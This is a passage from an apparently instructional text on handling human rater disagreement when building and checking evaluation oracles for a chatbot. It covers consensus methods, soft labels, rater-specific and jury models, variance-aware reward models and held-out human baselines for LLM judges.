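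When disputes remain, a team can ask someone, often a senior rater, to settle them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people rechecked disputed labels about whether language models had made things up. They judged each item separately and then discussed it, and a professor and an assistant professor approved the results. According to the paper, the approvers had no experience with the subject matter. A senior person can make the final labels consistent, but may not know the facts needed to make them correct.

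In an open discussion, raters explain their labels to each other and may change them. The Delphi method lets experts exchange reasons without meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and justifies the answers. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. Anonymity makes it harder for a dominant person to sway the others.

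In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior software engineers rank eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand, over three Delphi rounds. The engineers settled on a stable ranking, which the researchers compared with 14 measures taken from 44 students. The best match was the time students needed to answer questions about the code's inputs and outputs. The students had no part in the engineers' discussion, so this match is some evidence that the ranking was not arbitrary. But with 14 measures and only eight pieces of code, a few good matches could arise by chance.

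*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that consensus methods often lose the conditions attached to experts' answers. For example, "a refund is fine if the parcel is very late" may become "a refund is fine" in the summary.

### What changed when three raters debated

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a debate among three raters who were also co-authors. They checked software that three AI agents had written for 55 tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving a chart in a particular folder. The raters first worked alone with minimal instructions, for 58 hours in total. Any two of them disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the requirements, depending on the pair and the agent.

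The raters described judging outputs in different ways, which explains some of their disagreement. One normally passed code only if it ran and did what the task required, while another judged the code by reading it. One accepted a chart if it was in the right place and had the right content. Another considered a task incomplete if it had results but no clear code that produced them.

The three then debated for 9.5 hours until they agreed on every requirement. The table shows how often their earlier labels matched this consensus.

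| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 38bb | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Rater 231a | 92% | 87% | 89% |
| Rater cn9o | 83% | 76% | 78% |
| Majority of the three | 95% | 94% | 94% |

A majority vote taken before the debate would have differed from the consensus on only about 5% of requirements, or roughly 60 of the 1,095 verdicts. The debate took almost half an hour of the three experts' combined time for each verdict it changed.

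Zhuge and colleagues conclude that a majority vote corrects most individual errors, but they still recommend a debate when there are only a few raters. They assume that the consensus is closer to the truth than the earlier labels. However, the same three people produced both, and the consensus would also resemble the majority vote if the outvoted rater usually gave in. To find out whether the consensus was more accurate, someone outside the debate would have to check the disputed requirements, for example by running the code.

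### Which disputes does discussion resolve?

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied discussions among 316 workers on Mechanical Turk. One task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, which the researchers did not define. The other was to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place, and this task came with a written definition. Each task had 40 texts. The study had four stages, which started an hour apart:

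1. Workers labelled ten texts alone, marked their evidence and said how confident they were.
2. The software formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They explained their labels in a text chat, using pseudonyms.
3. They discussed the text again. Each then privately chose a final label or "irresolvable", and gave reasons for the disagreement.
4. They saw each other's final answers and said why the dispute had or had not ended.

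Some workers dropped out, which left 308 usable groups. Of these, 206 had three people, split two against one, and the other 102 had two people who disagreed. A dispute counted as resolved if everyone in the group chose the same final label.

Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute if their members blamed it on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In a statistical model, the odds of agreement were 88% lower if everyone blamed personal taste than if nobody did, and 77% lower for each of the other two reasons. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. The sarcasm task itself was not significantly harder to agree on than the task with a definition.

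When disputes did end, workers often said that someone had pointed out an overlooked detail, a false assumption or the wording of the definition. In the company's case, discussion could quickly settle whether a reply gives a delivery date, but it is less likely to settle whether a machine should claim to be sorry.

Workers' F1 scores were significantly higher after discussion on the 25 sentences about people and places for which the researchers knew the right answers. Two smaller groups reconsidered their labels without discussion, and neither improved, even though one could see how others had voted. This suggests that hearing reasons helped, but the researchers left out "irresolvable" answers, which may have removed some of the hardest sentences from the final scores.

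Groups that reached agreement were less likely to be right if their members thought the case needed more expertise. The company should therefore look up facts such as the courier's timetable before it starts a discussion.

### Do raters agree because they are convinced?

Raters may also give in because they are outnumbered, a manager disagrees with them or they want to finish work. Schaekermann and colleagues checked for conformity in 136 discussions where two people disagreed with one. The majority's label won in about half of them, which they interpret as evidence that their method discourages groupthink. But the other half includes disputes that stayed unresolved, so the result does not show that lone dissenters persuaded the majority as often as the majority persuaded them. The workers also had a financial reason to agree, because they could earn an extra $0.50 if everyone in the group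 chose the correct answer.

Agreement after a discussion is harder to interpret when some raters stay silent, because a silent rater may have been convinced or may just have stopped paying attention. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports how many of 100 human groups reached full consensus. The figure was 24% with the data set's usual method of tracking answers, but 57% when the researchers counted only people who had posted at least one message. In more than half of the groups, at least one person had posted nothing.

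Discussion does not always help, even when there is a right answer. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read a debate between two AI systems about a little-known scientific or technological development and decided which side was right. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, although this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Small groups then discussed the question for three to ten minutes, after which accuracy was 62%. Combining the individual answers by vote instead gave 62.5%, or 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. These differences are small, but voting did at least as well as discussion and took less time.

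Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three LLM judges, all copies of one model instructed to start from conflicting beliefs. In a free discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, they changed their answers 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The percentages may be very different for people. Still, Schaekermann and colleagues cite jury research in which requiring a unanimous verdict led to more changes of mind and more confidence in the result. The company therefore should not treat its raters' confidence after a long meeting as proof that they are right.

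Clearer instructions can also lead raters to agree on the wrong standard. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a clarified rubric brought LLM judges closer to each other but not to people.

### Guarding against false agreement

The company should record every rater's label before the raters discuss them. If it keeps only the labels from after a discussion, its raters will seem to agree perfectly. The original labels also let it count how often a discussion ends with the label chosen by the majority, or by the most senior person. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports agreement from before its two raters resolved their differences. They separately labelled 100 replies from language models, agreed every time on whether the model had complied with the request, and had a kappa of 0.82 on whether a refusal was explicit.

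Raters should write down a reason with their first label, and another if they change it. "I missed the delivery date" is a good reason to change a label, but "everyone else passed it" is not. Private final votes and an "irresolvable" option make it easier for raters to keep disagreeing. To check whether raters gave in because of fatigue or pressure, the company can ask them to relabel some of the settled replies alone a few days later. If many go back to their original labels, the discussion probably did not convince them.

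The company should also keep the dissenting labels and reasons after it chooses a verdict. The two raters who failed a reply because the courier does not deliver on Fridays may be outvoted, but the company can still check their claim about the courier.

### Turning a dispute into a rubric clause

Aleti suggests using contested items to work out a team's policy, and having the learner pick cases that challenge the team's views. A discussion then produces a rule that applies to many outputs, as well as a label for one. GrowLoop's rubric grew similarly, from mismatches between experts' ratings and a judge's scores.

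*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how experts can best contribute to such rules. Two experts had met weekly for six months to improve a rubric for labelling tutoring strategies. The researchers had six language models label 6,595 statements from tutoring sessions using the earliest version of that rubric. Experts then labelled some of the statements the models disagreed about most and explained their reasoning, and a language model revised the rubric accordingly.

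With this rubric, language models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the rubric from the six months of meetings. When experts instead answered general questions about the disputes without seeing the statements, the best result was 60.5%. Reasons tied to particular cases seem especially useful. The meetings were still useful because they also produced the agreed labels that the researchers used as the standard. The experts who gave the reasons already knew the task, and the study measured how well models, not people, could follow each rubric.

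Suppose the five raters' written reasons show that they split three to two over the late-parcel reply, which refunds the delivery fee, because the guidelines do not mention refunds. They cannot settle this by discussion because they don't set the refund policy. The manager who does adds a clause:

*The chatbot may refund the delivery fee if the parcel is at least ten days late. Fail any reply that promises any other refund.*

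Before using the clause, the company has the raters apply it separately to a few similar replies.

| Reply | Days late | Raters' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds the delivery fee | 14 | Pass |
| Refunds the delivery fee | 3 | Fail |
| Refunds the whole order | 14 | Fail |
| Offers to ask a colleague about a refund | 3 | Split |

The last reply reveals a gap in the clause, because some raters count an offer to ask as a promise. The manager decides it is not and adds a sentence to the clause to say so. The company then tests the new wording on fresh replies, with raters who were not in the discussion. If they agree too, the clause probably works without the explanations the first group heard.

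The company has to relabel the earlier replies that the clause affects, as it would after any change of criteria. The oracle's input must also include how late each parcel is. If the input contains only the conversation and the customer doesn't mention the delay, the oracle cannot distinguish the first reply in the table from the second, however consistent the labels are.

One rater may still think refunds encourage false complaints. Under prescriptive labelling, this rater applies the clause anyway, and the company keeps the objection on file in case complaints rise.

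A clause about grovelling apologies would be harder to write. If the company allowed only one "sorry" per reply, its raters would soon agree on which replies break the rule. But they would be agreeing only on how often the word appears, and customers might still find the permitted apology insincere.

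## Should the oracle predict the spread of opinion instead of one verdict?

Raters sometimes still disagree after discussion and clearer instructions. If three of ten raters still find an apology insincere, the company can train its oracle to predict that share instead of a single verdict. Researchers call the share of raters choosing each verdict a soft label, and a single verdict such as "pass" a hard label. Soft labels keep the disagreement that a majority vote discards, so the company can decide later how much to tolerate.

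### Training on the share of raters

Soft-label training uses the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary classifier, with a share in place of the yes-or-no label:

−[*s* ln *p* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*)].

Here *s* is the share of raters who failed the reply, and *p* is the oracle's predicted probability of a fail. Suppose seven raters pass a reply and three fail it. The hard target is 0, because most raters passed it, and the soft target is 0.3.

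| Predicted probability of a fail | Loss with the hard target | Loss with the soft target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The hard target pushes the prediction towards 0, as if nobody had objected. With the soft target, the loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.3. Even then the loss is 0.61, because no prediction can match every rater when they disagree.

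Label smoothing is an easier way to make an oracle less certain. It mixes a little of every verdict into each hard label, so the target for every passed reply might be 0.1 instead of 0. Kohli compared smoothing with soft labels on 3,113 pairs of statements, each with 100 labels for how the two statements relate. Smoothing brought the predictions closer to the raters' answers on average, but it did not improve how well the model's uncertainty matched the raters' disagreement. The correlation between the two was 0.64 with soft labels, 0.49 with majority labels and at most 0.49 with smoothing. Soft labels still did best when Kohli tested the models against 20 raters whose labels were not used in training.

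The model predicted the most common answer 78% of the time with soft labels and 77% with majority labels. Ohman and Koufakou found that hard labels may give the best F1 scores for emotions in the novel they studied, while soft labels better reflect the raters' differences, though they had only three raters. A company that only wants to know what most raters would say therefore gains little from soft labels.

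### Showing the labels one at a time

The company can train this way without calculating any shares. Training goes through the data many times, and the program can label the example reply a fail in about 30% of the rounds and a pass in the rest. The average loss is 0.3 × (−ln *p*) + 0.7 × (−ln(1 − *p*)), which is the same as the soft-label loss. Individual training steps are more random, but they have the same target.

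Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested whether it matters how the program receives the raters' labels in training. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with labels from about 50 people each, and measured the cross-entropy between the program's predictions and the raters' answers on new photographs. With all the labels, the cross-entropy was 0.505 when the program drew a new label for each photograph in every round, and 0.510 with soft labels. With majority labels, it was 0.728.

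With five labels per photograph, drawing labels gave a loss of 0.560 and soft labels 0.586. Drawing labels also did better with 10, 25 and 50 labels, but each comparison used five training runs, and none is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The benefit of redrawing labels frequently was clearer. When the program kept each drawn label for 50 rounds, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669, probably because the model had time to memorise the label.

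These results come from photographs, so the figures for customer replies will probably differ. But the two methods have the same target for any kind of data, so a company with five labels per reply can use whichever is easier to program.

### How many raters per reply?

A few raters give only a rough estimate of the share of all potential raters who would fail a reply. If that share is 30%, three raters will all pass the reply 34% of the time, five will 17% of the time, and ten will 3% of the time. A model can average out some of these errors over many similar replies.

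Kohli trained models on random subsets of the raters to find out how many raters are enough. The table shows how much of the improvement from using all raters' labels instead of majority labels the models achieved with each number of raters. "Match" is how close the predicted shares were to the raters' shares, and "ranking" is how well the model's uncertainty followed the raters' disagreement. The safety data are 990 conversations from the DICES project, each rated by at least 58 people.

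| Raters per item | Statement pairs: match | Statement pairs: ranking | Safety: match | Safety: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About ten raters were enough for a good match, but finding the contested items took 20 to 50. Kohli explains that the match depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which can be estimated well from a few raters, while the ranking also depends on the smaller shares.

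The experiment kept the number of items fixed, so it does not show whether a company should use its next thousand labels to add raters per reply or to add replies. Kohli also used every rater's labels on a separate set of items to choose the best version of each model, so a company with only ten raters per reply throughout may do somewhat worse.

### Predicting individual raters

A rater-specific model takes a reply and a rater's identity or earlier labels, and predicts what that rater would answer. Averaging the predictions for all raters gives a distribution. The individual predictions can also show whether the same raters object every time, which a single predicted share, such as 40% objecting, cannot.

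*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third and most recent edition of the Learning With Disagreements competition. Fifteen teams submitted predictions of the distribution of labels, the individual raters' labels, or both. The table shows the errors in predicting individual raters' labels. For irony and statement pairs, the error is the share of wrong labels. For the other two datasets, it is the average distance between the predicted score and the rater's score, as a percentage of the scale's length.

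| Data | Raters | Training labels per rater | Always the most common label | Overall winner | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies, nine languages | 506 | 120 | 31.6% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| Sarcasm, scored 1 to 6 | 872 | 29 | 23.9% | 15.6% | 17.2% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, scored −5 to 5 | 4 | 400 | 36.2% | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| How two statements relate | 4 | 361 | 34.5% | 27.0% | 12.4% |

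The winning entry, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, was a language model with 12 billion parameters. They prompted it with some of a rater's earlier labels, usually 16 to 35, followed by the new item. They then averaged the predictions for the item's raters to estimate the distribution. The runners-up also combined predictions for individual raters (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*).

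The raters' earlier labels were much more useful than their backgrounds. When Sorensen and Choi reduced the labels to a single example, the error rose from 15.6% to 18.5% for sarcasm and from 11.9% to 21.6% for the paired questions. When they removed age, gender and other background details, the error stayed at 15.6% for sarcasm and rose to only 12.2% for the paired questions.

The results for irony are weaker. Always giving the same answer was wrong about 32% of the time, and the winning model was wrong 29% of the time. Its predicted distributions missed the observed share of "ironic" labels by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simplest baseline. (The organisers report the Manhattan distance, which adds the gaps for both labels and is therefore twice as large.) Some of this error is unavoidable because each item had about five raters. If 30% of all potential raters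 would call a reply ironic, the share among five of them will differ from 30% by 17 points on average.

For sarcasm, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted labels would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. If a rater chose 6, a prediction of 5 is therefore a smaller mistake than a prediction of 1. The winner averaged 0.75 points, compared with 1.17 for the baseline.

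On the two data sets with four raters, the best teams also used the raters' written explanations, and each test had only 50 items. More importantly for a company, every rater in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a model can predict the judgments of a new rater, let alone those of a customer who has never labelled anything.

### A jury of predicted raters

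Once a model can predict individual raters, the company can choose which of them should decide. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed such a system for toxic comments. Its user describes a panel, for example twelve people of whom six are women. The system then works as follows:

1. It draws twelve raters from the data who fit the description.
2. It predicts how toxic each of them would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4.
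3. It averages the twelve scores.
4. It repeats this with 100 panels and takes the median result as the verdict.

It also shows how many of the panels would have decided differently. The model combines a language model with the kind of software that predicts which films a viewer will like. It uses the text of the comment, the rater's identity and the rater's group characteristics, such as gender, race and political affiliation.

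Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 comments with five labels each, from 17,280 raters. Its predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment for all raters. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how each individual rates. The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, and the full model reduced this to 0.65.

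The researchers also had 550 comments with ten raters each, which served as real panels. The model's prediction of a panel's average score was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

They then asked moderators of online communities to design panels, and 16 of the designs were usable. On average, the proportion of non-White people on the panels was nearly three times that in the training data. The panels' verdicts differed from those of the ordinary classifier on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that raters disagreed about more than usual. But the comparison changed the model as well as the make-up of the panel. A panel with the same make-up as the training data might also have differed from the ordinary classifier on some comments, so the moderators' choices may account for less than 13.6%.

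#### Who should choose the panel?

Gordon and colleagues leave the choice to whoever builds the classifier, but advise them to involve the people it affects and to publish the panel's make-up. They warn that a user could exclude a group on purpose, and that an organisation could try to avoid blame by attributing its decisions to the "jury". The organisation has to take responsibility for those decisions because a simulated jury cannot.

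For the tone of customer replies, the panel should resemble the customers who will read them. The company might add seats for a particular group when a reply concerns that group, which the system allows. A jury is not suitable for refund rules, because the company wants one policy applied consistently. The company should fix the panel's make-up before seeing the chatbot's results. Otherwise, it could keep trying panels until one rates the chatbot highly.

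The panel also consists of predicted raters, who never discuss anything. Drawing 100 panels reduces the effect of a few badly predicted raters, but if the model predicts most people in a group badly, the errors will appear in every panel.

### A reward model with a mean and a spread

Reward models can represent disagreement too. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an even split between two replies can only mean that their scores are equal. But the split could also mean that one reply is bland and the other is one that people either love or hate. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore give each reply an average score *r* and a spread *s*. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

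*P*(A preferred to B) = Φ[(*r*A − *r*B) / √(*s*A² + *s*B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

Comparisons alone cannot determine the spread, because multiplying every score and spread by the same positive number never changes a prediction. For example, the formula gives a probability of 76% when the scores are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, and also when the scores are 2 and 0 and both spreads are 2, so a spread of 2 has no fixed meaning. In the experiments, a model trained only on comparisons did about as well as Bradley–Terry, and its spreads largely followed its scores.

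Fang and colleagues solve this with two anchors, which are fixed points on the score scale (say, 0 and 1). Each reply gets two extra yes-or-no labels, one for whether it reaches the lower anchor and one for the higher. For the chatbot, raters could answer "Is this reply acceptable?" for the lower anchor and "Is it good?" for the higher.

| | Raters who find it acceptable | Raters who find it good | Average score | Spread |
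|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Reply B | 69% | 50% | 1 | 2 |

Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the numbers that Φ turns into the two shares. They are 1 and 0 for reply A, and 0.5 and 0 for reply B. The spread is the distance between the anchors divided by *z*₁ − *z*₂, and the average score is the lower anchor plus the spread times *z*₁. With only the first question, a share of 84% could come from an average score of 1 with a spread of 1, or an average score of 2 with a spread of 2.

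The two replies have the same average score, but nearly twice as many raters would find reply B unacceptable (31% versus 16%). An ordinary reward model would treat them as equally good.

Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets of disputed preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. The table shows how often a three-billion-parameter model picked the preferred reply on two public tests. The model's anchors came from an LLM judge.

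| Training data and test | Bradley–Terry | With two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, tested on RewardBench | 71.7% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, tested on PPE-P | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, tested on RewardBench | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, tested on PPE-P | 60.9% | 61.4% |

The gains on RewardBench are large, but they may not come from modelling disagreement. The anchor labels came from existing reward models and strong language models, so they reflected what those models had learned about good replies. Each reply had a single score from one such model, so the anchors contained no disagreement between people. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true spread, the method recovered it. A company that wants the spread to describe its raters should have several of them answer the two anchor questions.

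### Turning a share into a decision

The chatbot must still either send a reply or hold it back. The company can set the cut-off the same way as the classifier's threshold. Suppose a false pass does five times as much harm as a false fail, and a share *s* of customers would find the reply unacceptable. If a false fail counts as one unit of harm, passing the reply does 5*s* units on average and blocking it does 1 − *s*, so the company should block a reply when the predicted share of fail verdicts is above one-sixth, or about 17%. It would pass reply A from the previous example, but block reply B and the apology that three of ten raters failed, although the majority passed the apology.

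With five raters, a single fail is a 20% share. If the company applied the rule directly to their labels, any rater could block a reply by clicking the wrong button. The oracle's prediction is a better basis for the decision because it draws on labels for many similar replies.

The predicted share of raters who fail a reply is different from the probability that the reply is wrong. If 30% of raters find an apology insincere, about 30% of similar customers may dislike it, and none of them is mistaken. But if three of ten raters fail a reply because of its delivery date, the date is either right or wrong for everyone. Suppose good and bad replies are equally common and each rater is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that the date is wrong is then about 0.1%. If those three raters are the only ones who know the courier's timetable, the probability is close to 100%.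 The one-sixth rule works for both kinds of question, but for a factual one the company first has to estimate the probability of an error or look up the date.

#### Sending contested replies to people

The oracle can also have a third verdict, "refer", which sends the reply to an employee. Suppose a referral is half as bad as a false fail and the employee always resolves the problem. Referral is then the best option when the predicted share is between 10% and 50%.

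| Predicted share of fails | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of referring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Pass |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 60% | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Block |

If a referral costs more than 0.83, the company should never refer a reply, because passing or blocking is always at least as cheap.

The employee can resolve a dispute about a delivery date by checking the date. If the dispute is about taste, an employee who only chooses "pass" or "fail" would leave as many customers dissatisfied as the oracle, and the company would also have paid for the referral. The employee has to be able to do something more useful, such as rewriting the apology or taking the customer's earlier messages into account.

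A prediction of 30% may only mean that the oracle was trained on too few similar replies, as with the replies about customs fees. Replies with too little training data should go to raters for labelling, while replies known to divide people should go to whoever can rewrite them or change the policy.

### Cost, thin data and minority vetoes

The oracle can learn to predict a distribution from one label per training reply, if the raters are chosen randomly and many of the replies are similar. With a budget of 3,000 labels, the company could collect one label for each of 2,000 training replies and 20 labels for each of 50 held-out replies. This split follows from the loss formula, but Kohli's experiments did not test it. The 50 held-out replies would allow only a rough check of the oracle's predictions.

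Rater-specific models may also have very few labels from each person. Most raters in the jury data had labelled only about 20 comments. The model fills the gaps with labels from similar raters, which can erase the views of someone unlike the rest. Because of this risk, Gordon and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately for each group. Their system also does not form a panel if the data contain too few suitable people.

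A company with five regular raters has the opposite problem. It may have hundreds of labels from each rater and predict their labels well, but five people can't represent all its customers. It could use the rater-specific model to understand its team's disputes, and collect a few labels from each person in a much larger group to estimate how opinion varies among its customers.

The company is choosing whose opinion counts, and some critics will object to that, but it makes the same choice less visibly when it uses a majority vote. A distribution can also give a small group a lot of power. Under the one-sixth rule, a group that makes up 20% of the panel can block any reply that all its members dislike. This may be right for insults aimed at that group but wrong for a harmless joke about the weather, so the company may need to weigh different kinds of complaint differently.

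Juries based on background also require raters to disclose private information, such as their sexual orientation, which could leak. The company can often predict labels without collecting this information, since raters' earlier labels were more useful than their backgrounds in the experiments by Sorensen and Choi. It would still need some background information to check whether the panel resembles its customers.

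## How can an oracle be checked when its human judges disagree?

A company usually checks a finished oracle by measuring how often it agrees with the pooled label of several raters, and comparing this with how often two raters agree with each other. This comparison favours the oracle, because the pooled label contains fewer mistakes than the single rater's label that each person is compared with. In the earlier example, where raters are right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, two raters agree on 74.5% of replies, while the majority of five is right on 97%. An oracle exactly as accurate as one rater would therefore agree with that majority on 83% of replies, and so appear better than a person.

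A sixth rater would also agree with the majority of those five on 83% of replies. This figure is the held-out human baseline. To calculate it, the company leaves out each rater in turn and measures how well that rater agrees with the pooled label of the others. An oracle that scores 83% is about as good as one more rater if the baseline is 83%, but worse if the baseline is 90%.

### Grouping items by agreement

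A single score for all replies can also hide where the oracle goes wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, therefore grouped items by how much the raters agreed. One of their datasets contains pairs of statements, and each pair has five labels for how the statements relate. The table compares the raters with the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using Krippendorff's alpha.

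| Raters who chose the most common label | Share of items | Agreement between raters | Agreement of the model with the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model does worse than people on the clear items and appears to do better on the contested ones. These differences nearly cancel out, so the model seems to match people overall.

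Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that even random labels can appear to outperform human raters on contested items. If two raters disagree about whether a reply passes, a coin toss will always agree with one of them. The two raters never agree with each other on such replies, so the coin's agreement with them cannot be lower than their own and will usually be higher.

Grouping exposes this illusion, but it can create another one among the clear items. Raters agree perfectly on these items because the researchers selected them for unanimity. Some may be unanimous by luck, and a new rater would not match all of them either, so the gap between the raters' 1.00 and the model's 0.83 probably exaggerates the model's weakness.

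Elangovan and colleagues also suggest comparing the full spread of scores. With only three raters per reply, the company cannot reliably estimate the spread for each reply, but it can group replies by the raters' median score and compare the spread of the raters' scores in each group with the oracle's. The researchers measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Plotting the scores can also show how an oracle's scores differ from the raters'. When the model Mistral Large judged how coherent summaries were, its alpha with the raters' median was 0.49, which gives little indication of what went wrong. A chart showed that the model never gave the lowest score and hardly ever the highest, although the raters' median was the highest score for more than 24% of the summaries.

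### Three software tasks with a fairer baseline

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, from November 2026, added the held-out human baseline to this kind of grouping. The researchers reanalysed three collections of ratings:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each with three ratings from 1 to 5 for content, conciseness and fluency
- 400 commit messages, the notes developers write when they change code, which six people rated from 0 to 4 for how well they explain what changed and why
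- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students rated from 1 to 5 for readability.

For each collection, the table shows how well the LLM judge that did best in the original study agrees with the raters' median. It also shows how well a held-out rater agrees with the median of the other raters. All figures are alphas.

| Task | Judge | Judge's agreement | Held-out human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
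| Summaries of Java code: content | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Summaries of Java code: conciseness | GPT-4-turbo | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Summaries of Java code: fluency | GPT-4-turbo | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Summaries of Python code: content | GPT-4-turbo | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Summaries of Python code: conciseness | GPT-4-turbo | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Summaries of Python code: fluency | GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Commit messages: what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
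| Commit messages: why | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The judge scores below the baseline in every row, although the gaps for "why" and readability are not statistically significant. The usual comparison would have favoured the judge on these two, because agreement between two raters is only 0.69 for "why" and 0.23 for readability.

The researchers then sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus. For commit messages, high consensus meant that all six raters gave the same score, partial meant that their scores spanned one point, and low meant that they spanned two or more. Half of the messages had low consensus on "why".

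On those contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while agreement between raters was 0.40. A held-out rater's agreement with the pooled label was 0.57, so most of GPT-4's lead came from the pooled label being easier to agree with than a single rater. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also treated GPT-4 as a seventh rater and compared it with one person at a time. Its average agreement with a rater was 0.46, compared with 0.39 between two raters, a small but significant lead.

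#### A human judge gets the same advantage

Some distortion remains even with a held-out baseline. Suppose three raters give a summary 2, 3 and 4, which makes it contested. If the company leaves out the rater who gave 2, the median of the others is 3.5. If it leaves out the rater who gave 4, the median is 2.5. The held-out rater tends to disagree with the others because the company picked the summary for its conflicting scores. The oracle's score played no part in the selection, so it can be 3 and match the pooled label.

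This seems to have happened with the code summaries. On the most contested ones, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the raters' median score for content was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, which was 0.43 above the held-out baseline of about zero in both languages. To test whether this lead showed better judgement, the researchers put each of the three raters in the judge's place in turn. They used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested, then compared the set-aside rater with those two.

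The human "judge" also appeared to beat the other two raters, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Its original lead is therefore no evidence that it judges contested summaries better than people do.

Having six raters allows a cleaner solution, in which three decide which items are contested and the other three provide the pooled label and the baseline. When the researchers tried all 20 ways of splitting the commit-message raters, GPT-4's average lead on contested "why" messages fell to 0.03. They also tested for the opposite distortion on items with high consensus. When they chose the clear messages without using the held-out rater's labels, human agreement on those messages fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4 still did significantly worse. On readability,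 however, Mistral Large's shortfall on clear items halved and was no longer significant.

#### Do newer judges do better?

GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo date from 2023, so the researchers repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. *AltRA-Test*, from the same month, used newer models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The three newer models did not consistently improve on the original judge. None beat it in more than four of the nine comparisons. On summaries where the raters were unanimous, the newer models' agreement on content was between 0.52 and 0.68. All three used the original studies' prompts word for word, and prompts written for these models might have produced better results.

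The researchers also tested two methods that combine several judgements from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, several agents score an item separately and then negotiate a common score. SE-Jury combines the verdicts of different judging strategies. Both did well on readability, with agreement of 0.52 and 0.46. The human baseline was 0.40, and the three newer models reached at most 0.19. But SE-Jury did badly on commit messages, with agreement of 0.15 for "what" and −0.04 for "why". The readability result is also based on only 124 pieces of code, on which the nine students agreed poorly.

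#### A single score for comparing judges

A company that wants to rank several oracles may find a table of groups unwieldy. The same paper proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), a score of 0 for an oracle no closer to the raters than random scoring and 1 for one as close to them as they are to each other. For each item, it uses three average distances: *C* between two raters, *D* between the oracle and a rater, and *R* between a random score and a rater. The item's weight is

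*w* = max(0, *R* − *C*),

and the oracle's score is

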